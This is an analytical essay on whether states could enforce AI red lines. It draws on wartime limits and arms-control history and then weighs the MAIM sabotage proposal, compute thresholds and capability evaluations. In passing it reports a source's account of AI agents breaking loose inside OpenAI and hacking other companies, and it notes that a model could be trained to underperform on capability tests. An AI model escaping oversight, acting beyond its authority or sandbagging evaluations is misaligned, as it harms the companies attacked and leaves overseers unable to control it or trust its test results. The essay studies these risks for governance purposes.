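Each side, though, proposed a limit that suited it, so the pledge's focus on an act doesn't fully explain why it spread while the draft treaty stalled. The United States had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could hit a satellite, so it had little need for another destructive test. Russia and China were worried about American weapons in orbit and had less to lose from banning such weapons.

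### Gas, bombs and submarines

The Second World War suggests that distinct acts don't make good limits by themselves. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) asks why Britain and Germany kept one limit on how they fought each other and abandoned two. All three limits concerned acts, and the side on the receiving end could usually tell when one was breached.

| Way of fighting | Limit in 1939 | What Britain and Germany did |
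| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison gas | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 | Neither used it on the battlefield |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | The London Protocol of 1936, under which a submarine generally had to get crew and passengers to safety before sinking a ship | A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war, and Germany dropped its remaining restrictions in stages |
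| Bombing of civilians | No treaty written for air war, but both governments accepted a public appeal from President Roosevelt | Both held back at first, but by September 1940 each was bombing the other's cities |

The submarine rule was the most precise of the three but failed first, while restraint in bombing lasted for months under the weakest rule. So neither a rule's clarity nor its legal standing predicts the outcome very well.

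Legro attributes the pattern mostly to what he calls organizational culture, meaning each military service's settled beliefs about how wars ought to be fought. These beliefs affected what a service trained for, what equipment it bought, and what it told political leaders was possible. He does not think expected gains and losses explain the pattern either, with each side holding back when it expected to lose from escalation and going ahead when it expected to gain.

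The German navy's submarine arm had prepared for a war against merchant shipping, and it pressed to have the restrictions lifted. The British navy still thought mainly in terms of battleships and saw submarines as support for the main fleet. It therefore had less interest in using them against trade and kept to the rules for longer.

In the air, the positions were reversed. British air commanders had believed since the 1920s that they could win a war by bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had focused more on supporting armies. Britain began bombing industrial targets in the Ruhr, in western Germany, in May 1940, almost four months before Germany began its sustained bombing of London.

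Legro argues that the limit on gas held because the militaries that would have had to use it did not want to. German commanders wanted to move fast, and gas would have slowed their own troops. British commanders had little enthusiasm for it either, and when Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider using gas against Germany, they advised against it.

This also helps explain why some accidents led to escalation and others didn't. In August 1940 German aircraft dropped bombs on London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the following night. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas killed many people, but the incident didn't start a gas war.

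Legro's and Schelling's explanations can both be right, because Schelling's is about where rivals will stop if they want to stop, and Legro's is mostly about whether they want to. The three acts also differed in how easy they were to identify. Factories stood in the middle of cities and bombers often missed, so an attack on a legitimate target could look like an attack on civilians. Merchant ships carried guns and sailed with warships. It was much easier to tell whether someone had used gas. With one success and two failures, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from military culture and how much from the clarity of the line.

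Fear of retaliation probably mattered too. Japan used gas in China against forces that could not reply in kind. Still, Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons over the twentieth century. Among the other limits on acts that Morrow studied, those on targeting civilians generally failed and rules about prisoners had mixed results.

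For AI, Legro's study suggests looking at the organizations that could attack a data center or steal a model, as well as the lines rivals draw. A clear line may not restrain an intelligence agency for long if the agency has spent years preparing to sabotage computer systems and regards this as its ordinary work.

### Tonnage, range and enrichment

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known attempt to set numerical limits on military strength. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American opening proposal started from a fairly natural point: everyone would stop building and keep roughly the proportions they already had. Existing levels may be the best candidate for a limit that rivals could find without talking.

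But they still had to bargain over how strong each navy already was and what ratio to set. The Americans counted the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it, but the Japanese said it was finished and kept it. Japan also wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, not 60. It accepted 60 in return for a halt to new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, after American codebreakers had learned from its telegrams that it would give way.

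The treaty had no inspectors, but governments told each other the size of their new ships, and battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could often observe. The totals for battleships mostly held until Japan left the system at the end of 1936. Smaller differences in size were easier to hide, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons each. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers a country could have, so navies competed by building cruisers up to the maximum size.

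The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces came closer to limiting a capability. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors could do a lot to check compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

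The treaty ended in 2019 after a dispute about a capability level. The United States said a newer Russian missile could fly farther than 500 kilometers, and Russia said its maximum range was 480. Routine inspections had stopped in 2001. By the time of the dispute, neither government trusted the other much, so the missile may have been as much an opportunity to leave as a reason. Still, the argument was over what a weapon could do, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle it.

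The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran, for 15 years, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. Together with limits on centrifuges, these caps were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb during the deal's first decade. Specialists arrived at figures like 3.67 percent, which nobody would have guessed, by working backwards from the capability they feared to quantities that inspectors could weigh and test.

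The measuring worked well. In 2016 international inspectors twice found Iran less than a ton over a separate 130-ton limit on heavy water, which is used in some reactors, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and in July 2019 Iran openly passed the limits on its stockpile and on enrichment. Inspectors confirmed both within days. By April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60 percent. This time everyone agreed on the numbers, but the limits still collapsed because the deal behind them had broken down.

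AI has no obvious equivalent of a weighing scale or a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. Researchers can look inside an AI model, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Measurements of AI will presumably improve, but rivals would also have to give each other access to whatever they were measuring. The superpowers did not arrange such access for bombs until 1990.

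### The cases that leave no record

In each of these cases, someone proposed a number, such as 150 kilotons, 60 percent or 3.67 percent, and someone else accepted it, often after a long argument. The rivals never arrived at one just by watching each other, which fits the claim that levels are hard to settle tacitly. Agreeing on a level seems to require negotiation and a shared way to measure it, more than a treaty in force.

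The closest thing to an exception may be the cuts in production of nuclear weapons material that the United States and the Soviet Union announced in April 1964, without a treaty or inspections. But their leaders had arranged the announcements by letter, the two countries did not adopt a common number, and the United States already had more material than it thought it needed.

Tacit limits on capability levels may also be more common than historians have recorded, because they would be easy to miss. If two governments each held a weapons program at a certain size because they expected the other to do the same, a historian might see only two programs of about that size. There would be no written agreement, and perhaps no incident when one side exceeded the limit. A tacit limit on an act is easier to spot, because people notice when governments at war don't use gas on cities.

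The evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. Most of the limits on acts described here were set out in a text or at least a public statement, as was the 2015 understanding between the United States and China on commercial cyber theft. The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 was one of the least formal limits, and it lasted less than three years. These cases therefore mostly let us compare one kind of negotiated limit with another, while the claim about AI concerns limits that nobody has negotiated.

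Governments also tend to accept limits that don't require much sacrifice. The superpowers gave up very large nuclear tests when they had little more to learn from them, and the United States gave up destructive anti-satellite tests when it no longer needed them. The survival of such limits may be weak evidence that a country would keep to one that required it to stop just short of something it badly wants.

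## Can a capability level work as a red line between states?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the most developed plan for a red line based on what an AI project is about to achieve. The plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on a country stopping short of something it badly wants because it expects a rival to wreck the attempt. Much of the criticism concerns whether either side could tell where the line is.

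### The threat and the ladder

The plan starts from the fear that one state will have superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while its rivals don't. That state might develop new weapons fast enough to overwhelm the others, even those with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, imagines Beijing pulling ahead of the American labs and considers how Washington might respond. Promises would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise of peaceful use. Rivals would also have reason to fear a project whose developers lost control of it, since the damage might spread to other countries.

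A nuclear power can wait for a hostile act because it can still fire back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, finds that a nuclear first strike is worth trying only if the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is what the attacker loses in the war that follows if it doesn't, and *I* is what the attacker loses by making the attempt. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with a 50 percent chance of success needs a prize of more than 1,020, and one with a 10 percent chance needs more than 9,100. As the chance approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit.

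The paper argues that the race to build general AI has no such safeguard, because the loser couldn't hit back at a winner that dominated it in every field. If so, a state that waits for a hostile act will respond too late, so it has to draw its line at a capability its rival is about to gain, however hard that is to see. This is the best reason for a capability line, but it depends on the strong assumption that the loser couldn't hit back. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If enough missiles would survive, a threatened state could safely wait longer.

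Under MAIM, the threatened state would escalate in steps. The table gives an example of each step and an inference about what the target could learn from it.

| Step | Example | What the target could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Watching a rival's chip purchases and research staff | Nothing, unless it catches the spies |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run | That something failed, but perhaps not why |
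| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data center's computers | That a rival objects, and probably which one |
| Physical attack | Hitting a data center or its power supply | That the rival will risk a war |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | That the rival may be willing to fight one |

The ladder gives the target several chances to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the ladder also lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough.

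Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep the threats from escalating. States would say which projects they would attack, keep talking as the technology changed, and build data centers in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary consumer services. The measures are meant to delay the most dangerous projects for some years while governments work out something more reliable.

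### What the line forbids

MAIM targets "destabilizing AI projects", a phrase that could cover a great deal. The clearest example is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI research and development is fully autonomous and AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. AI that only assists human researchers does not count. MIRI quotes a more concrete description from Hendrycks, of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

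An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a line and names three critical capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. It ties the threat of sabotage most closely to the third, because AI systems that repeatedly build better ones could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close.

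Hendrycks expects that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect it. Thousands of AI systems working around the clock would need large data centers, which are hard to hide. But a data center serving customers looks much the same from outside, so a rival would also need spies or inspectors to find out what the computers were doing and how much work people still did.

This line is closer to a limit on acts than it first appears, since a company could have a system able to do AI research by itself and never start a recursion. A defender of the paper, commenting under a critical article, similarly calls a recursion an "application" of AI. So even the leading proposal for a capability line goes some way toward limiting what people do. But starting a recursion differs only in degree from AI-assisted research, which the line allows. The same data center may have been running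 that research the day before, with a few more people involved.

An absolute level of capability also may not matter at all. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that the United States would not automatically dominate China by reaching superintelligence a week earlier. Dominance would depend on the gap between them, and MAIM's defenders agree. Whether China could tolerate a given American system could then depend on whether China had one nearly as good. A rule like "no gas" doesn't require a state to compare itself with its rival, but to know whether it was about to cross a capability line, Washington would need to know how good China's best system was and how large Beijing believed the gap to be.

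### Does the line have to be precise?

MIRI argues that a state could approach a recursion in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. It expects the speedup researchers get from AI to increase smoothly, so a rival would never have an obvious moment to object. Once fully autonomous research was clearly under way, the rival might have too little time to stop it.

Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to do such research, creates other problems. A company that makes its model better at programming, perhaps just to sell more subscriptions, probably makes it better at AI research too. Developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding software flaws. An assessment made when training ends may also become outdated once the model gets better tools.

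Wildeford and Delaney make a similar objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. The major nuclear powers tolerate each other's weapons and threaten to respond to a launch, but AI development has no comparable event. In a footnote, though, they accept that for countries outside the official nuclear powers, the line is at building the weapon, and that this line is fairly clear. They therefore object to MAIM's capability line without claiming that such lines can never work.

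Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific activity, and that the case for disruption would be clear if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation by itself. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot down jets.

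They are right that a vague threat can deter, but their military examples involve acts that a state can easily avoid. A government that doesn't know how much damage to the American power grid would bring a nuclear response can leave the grid alone. A Russian pilot can stay out of NATO airspace. In both cases a state knows fairly well how to stay safe, even if it doesn't know how far it could go before the other side responded.

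To stay safe, a government that doesn't know how much automated research its rival will tolerate would have to stop far short of a recursion, and might have to take useful tools away from its own companies. The comparison with the law has a different weakness, because rival states have no court to decide what "reasonable" meant in a particular case and issue a decision that others can read later.

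Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack at "AGI" would be too vague to work. They expect governments to start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks about specific developments. This is plausible. Two governments might agree, for instance, that a person must approve each major experiment, a rule neither would have guessed the other had in mind. But they would then be relying on a negotiated limit, and they would still need a way to check that the person was actually reviewing each experiment before approving it.

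Talks can also fail when very little separates the two sides. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed on only one number, but the two countries agreed only to a partial ban.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, a state can use early steps on the ladder to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Elsewhere they say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible. Each claim is reasonable, but they don't fit together well. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project down, but it is a poor way to show a rival where the line is. A company whose training run fails may blame a bug. Even if it suspects sabotage, it has to guess who did it and which of its projects they objected to.

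### How a rival would find out

A state that draws and enforces a line alone avoids some of the trouble that allies have in coordinating a response, but it still has to know roughly how advanced its rival's AI is. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives several reasons why it may not know.

Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. AI development is also spread across many companies and sites, and a breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence agency can understand it.

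Arnold describes two mistakes a government might make. American analysts might see China buying large numbers of advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. That mistake could start a needless conflict. They might also miss a new model design that needed no unusual purchases, which could leave the United States too late to respond. If officials think being late would be fatal, they may attack on weak evidence, and a rival that expects this may attack first.

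More spying would reduce these mistakes, but an agent who gets into a lab to check how advanced its models are can probably steal something useful as well. The lab's government may therefore treat monitoring meant to keep MAIM stable as an attempt to catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to someone who blames MAIM for the danger, and governments might well consider sabotage even if nobody had written a paper about it. But it doesn't show that the red line would work, because MAIM relies on each side seeing what the other is doing and has a problem if they often can't.

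They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI calls a similar argument in the original paper circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to enforce a line if it needs inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed it. This objection is too strong if taken literally. A government with good spies might know enough to make a rough threat, and could use it to ask for better access. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, which would make spying easier. But it would get harder if developers improved their security, and they have plenty of commercial reasons to do so.

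The two sides disagree about how fast a recursion would move, which nobody yet knows. MIRI considers it plausible that one could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that if those projections are wrong, states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier line.

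### Whether sabotage would change anything

Even a visible red line needs an effective threat behind it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would reliably stop an AI project, since a state can rebuild data centers, move its training elsewhere, or put some of its computers underground. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, can be devastating with much less precise targeting.

MIRI gives some reasons to expect that sabotage would only delay an AI project. Developers who find that someone has interfered with training can go back to a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. In the exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed the projects without halting them. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is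 small, and people playing a game may not act as governments would.

RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman made a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI program whether it stops out of fear or continues and is attacked, so if sabotage might fail, it may as well continue. The attacker could change this calculation by threatening things outside the AI program, but MIRI warns that this would make a wider war more likely.

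Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it knew a recursion was especially likely to provoke an attack, it might choose a less dangerous way of developing AI. They also point out that today's best AI projects depend on a few huge data centers and a fragile supply of chips.

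This answers the claim that only a complete halt would count as success. But a threat can steer a rival toward safer methods only if the line is clear enough for the rival to know which methods the threat covers. A rival that expects sabotage whatever it does has little reason to give up the most productive method.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is making the threats. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did attack, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would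 happen.

The unclear line is one of several reasons to doubt the second step. If a perfectly clear line raised that figure from 60 to 80 percent, the total would still be only about 34 percent. By these estimates, which are one person's, clarity alone would not make MAIM likely to work. China would also have to fear an escalating war less than it feared American AI. And it would have to attack data centers while governments regard training AI as legitimate business, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger.

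The strongest objections seem to be those about visibility and the lack of a clear stopping place. The demand for perfect precision is unconvincing, as is the claim that sabotage is useless unless the victim can prove who did it. How well sabotage would work is uncertain, partly because it depends on how much effort states put into protecting their projects.

### The line in 2026

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of AI improving AI may already be visible, because coding agents now play a crucial role in building it. If so, a recursion is less likely to begin on a particular day than Hendrycks's image of a fleet of AIs might suggest. A company can let its systems write more of the code this month and choose more of the experiments next month without ever deciding to start a recursion.

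"Fully autonomous" has some advantage as a focal point because it is the end of the scale, and "no human involvement at all" stands out more than "80 percent automated." But a company can stay just short of it by keeping a few people to approve results, and its research might be almost as fast.

The last few percent of research work still done by people could matter to a project's speed. Suppose AI systems work 50 times as fast as people, and people still do a fraction *h* of the work. If each step has to wait for the one before, the project goes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/50) times as fast as it would with people alone.

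| Share of the work people still do | Speed compared with people alone |
| --- | --- |
| 50 percent | About 2 times |
| 20 percent | About 4.6 times |
| 5 percent | About 14 times |
| 1 percent | About 34 times |
| None | 50 times |

The figure of 50 is arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out the time experiments take to run, but it gives some support to both sides. Hendrycks and Khoja could say that full autonomy is different, since removing the last 5 percent of human work more than triples the speed. Their critics could say that the speed never jumps, and that a foreign government is unlikely to know whether people at a rival lab do 5 percent of the work or 1 percent.

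Events in 2026 also showed how much can happen inside a company before outsiders hear of it. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI publicly acknowledged this only at the end of July, and it became clear in August that the problem was much worse than the first announcements had implied. A delay of two or three months is a large part of the time that a recursion might take. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner than the public, so that delay is an upper limit on how late they would have been, at least if they were competent.

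A developer may not be sure what its own model can do, either. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for a company to take precautions, but an attack by a foreign government would be much harder to justify on the same basis.

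*Superintelligence Strategy* lists advanced hacking as one of three critical capabilities, so its arrival is a partial test of how a capability red line might work in practice. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation-state by March. The response they describe is a defensive project that Anthropic itself announced in April. This shows that a listed capability can appear in a model before anyone, including the company that trained it, has planned for it. It isn't strong evidence against MAIM, which ties sabotage mainly to autonomous AI research.

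Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival's leading AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, their term for very rapid self-reinforcing progress. A gradual transition makes that condition harder to meet. It could keep the peace for longer because officials never see enough to justify an attack, but officials could also become alarmed late and have to decide quickly.

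Some recent proposals try to make the outcome of the race less frightening, so that less depends on detecting a particular capability level. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough that a rival reaching AGI first would not be a disaster. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Another RAND strategy, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes tools for understanding frontier AI at home and abroad, including the computing power behind it, and for verifying possible agreements.

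If resilience worked, states would have less reason to attack at any capability level, and a mistaken estimate would do less harm. Resilience would not help much if a rival could gain complete dominance or lose control of its AI. MIRI, which takes both dangers seriously, would keep the threat of force but draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders are more likely to see these, but this line would also hold back many uses of AI that nobody fears.

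## Can compute limits or test results supply a clear number?

If "fully autonomous AI research" is too vague to serve as a line, governments could instead limit the computation used to train a model or the finished model's score on a test. Lawmakers and AI companies already use both kinds of limit, though mostly to decide which models need extra safeguards.

### Six powers of ten

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training a leading model takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10²⁵.

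The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The July 2026 text of the law, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still used that number. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

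MIRI has proposed the strictest limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban new runs of that size.

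*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them, including MIRI's, would make training illegal above a specific amount of computation.

| Operations | Who uses the number | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | MIRI's draft treaty | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines | The model usually counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it |
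| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | Training is illegal |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer has extra safety duties |
| 10²⁵ | One other proposed agreement | Training is illegal |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | The developer has duties concerning catastrophic risk |
| 10²⁷ | Two other proposed agreements | Training is illegal |

The compute thresholds chosen so far include every power of ten from 10²² to 10²⁷. They don't all conflict, since a reporting rule can sensibly start lower than a ban. But even the thresholds for the four proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand, so no single round number stands out.

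The EU also allows exceptions to its number. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that passes 10²⁵ must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model isn't especially capable. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the line. These exceptions make the rule more accurate, but they require an official to hear the arguments and decide, and rival states have no one in that role.

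### What a fixed limit permits after three years

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/27 as much after three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today.

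The threefold rate may be too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | What a run of 10²⁴ could match after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | A run of 8 × 10²⁴ today |
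| 3 times | Assumption in MIRI's draft | A run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | A run of 10²⁷ today |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | A run of about 10²⁹ today |

If algorithms improve at the rate that is Epoch AI's best guess, the strictest of the four proposed bans would allow models as capable in three years as the loosest would allow now. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, on the website of MIRI's own governance team, estimates even faster progress. It looks at the models that reached a given level of capability with the least computation so far, and finds that the computation needed halves about every two months.

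A treaty could lower its compute limit as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. If it fell tenfold each year, the limit would have to drop to 10²¹, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring, so developers could by then reach the forbidden capability in runs that nobody was monitoring.

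The draft also lets people keep small groups of chips unmonitored, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. This exemption looks safe now but may not stay safe as equally capable models take less computation to train. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 54 days, or in about a day and a half if the annual improvement were tenfold.

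Scher and colleagues know this, so they would also restrict research into better training methods. They think this restriction could be verified because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They may be right, but two rivals could hardly agree on which experiments were off limits without talking.

However, a limit on training might slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, because some of the improvements behind those gains help much more in large runs than in small ones. Ho describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments were far smaller than any modern training run, so it is hard to say how much negotiators could rely on this effect.

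### What the training count leaves out

The number of operations used in training would be an imperfect guide to capability even if methods never improved. A model can do better on a hard problem if it does more computation after training, while working on the problem. OpenAI's o-series models, which began to appear in 2024, did much more of this than earlier models. A limit on training also doesn't stop a government from running a million copies of a permitted model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms for running models cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about three each year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that experts still disagree about whether a threshold should include the computation used to run a model.

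Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a different gap. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with only 3 percent of the computation. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a nearly equal copy would need 3 × 10²⁴, under the EU's line. The ratio may well be worse for today's models. But a trailing country can distill its rival's products, so a limit on large runs might restrain the leader more than the follower.

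Developers also improve models after the main round of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. A foreign analyst who ranked the two by computation would have wrongly placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. SB 53 counts later training toward its total, and MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models. These rules help, but they require someone to track everything that anyone does to a model after its release.

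California's legislators seem to have expected trouble with their number. In the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they accept that models behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, which may require another law.

### Testing the model instead

A test avoids most of these problems because it measures the feared ability more directly, however the developer produced it. The leading American companies have written frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required stronger protections for models that could substantially help someone make, for example, biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical"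 thresholds for hacking.

Officials or engineers have to interpret the wording of these thresholds. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Even when a test produces a score, someone has to decide which score meets the definition.

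OpenAI had to make this judgment in the summer of 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, which it said in August might be Critical. It then gathered more evidence and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that it now believed the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release on September 3.

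The company had the model, its own testers and several weeks, and it reached a clear answer. This is some evidence that a capability threshold written in words can work inside one organization. Anthropic, however, had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed its stronger protections when it applied them in May 2025. It applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

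In both cases, the companies added safeguards when their models crossed the line, but still released them. OpenAI kept Astra's most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That makes it harder for criminals to misuse Astra, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government worried about what OpenAI, or the American government, might do with the full version.

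### Judging a rival's model from outside

A rival government would have had trouble reaching OpenAI's conclusion by itself. It could not openly use the model until the September release, and the public version had safeguards and lacked some of the features that mattered most. Foreign testers who used it to try to break into a well-defended network would have learned more from success than from failure, because after a failure they would not have known whether the model lacked the ability or was refusing to use it.

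So other governments would mostly have relied on OpenAI's announcement. An announcement is common knowledge, unlike secret intelligence. If companies always declared honestly when they crossed a threshold, rivals could use those declarations as the shared measurement they otherwise lack.

But when OpenAI made its announcement, reaching Critical meant extra work and some delay. If it had meant that a foreign power might sabotage the company's data centers, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep quiet or to decide that its tests were inconclusive. A company could also train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. A threshold that relies on developers' own reports may stop working once a rival uses it as a red line.

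A regulator can usually demand more from a developer than a rival state can. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Companies accept this because they want to sell in Europe. A rival state usually lacks this leverage over a foreign developer, especially over a model kept for internal or military use.

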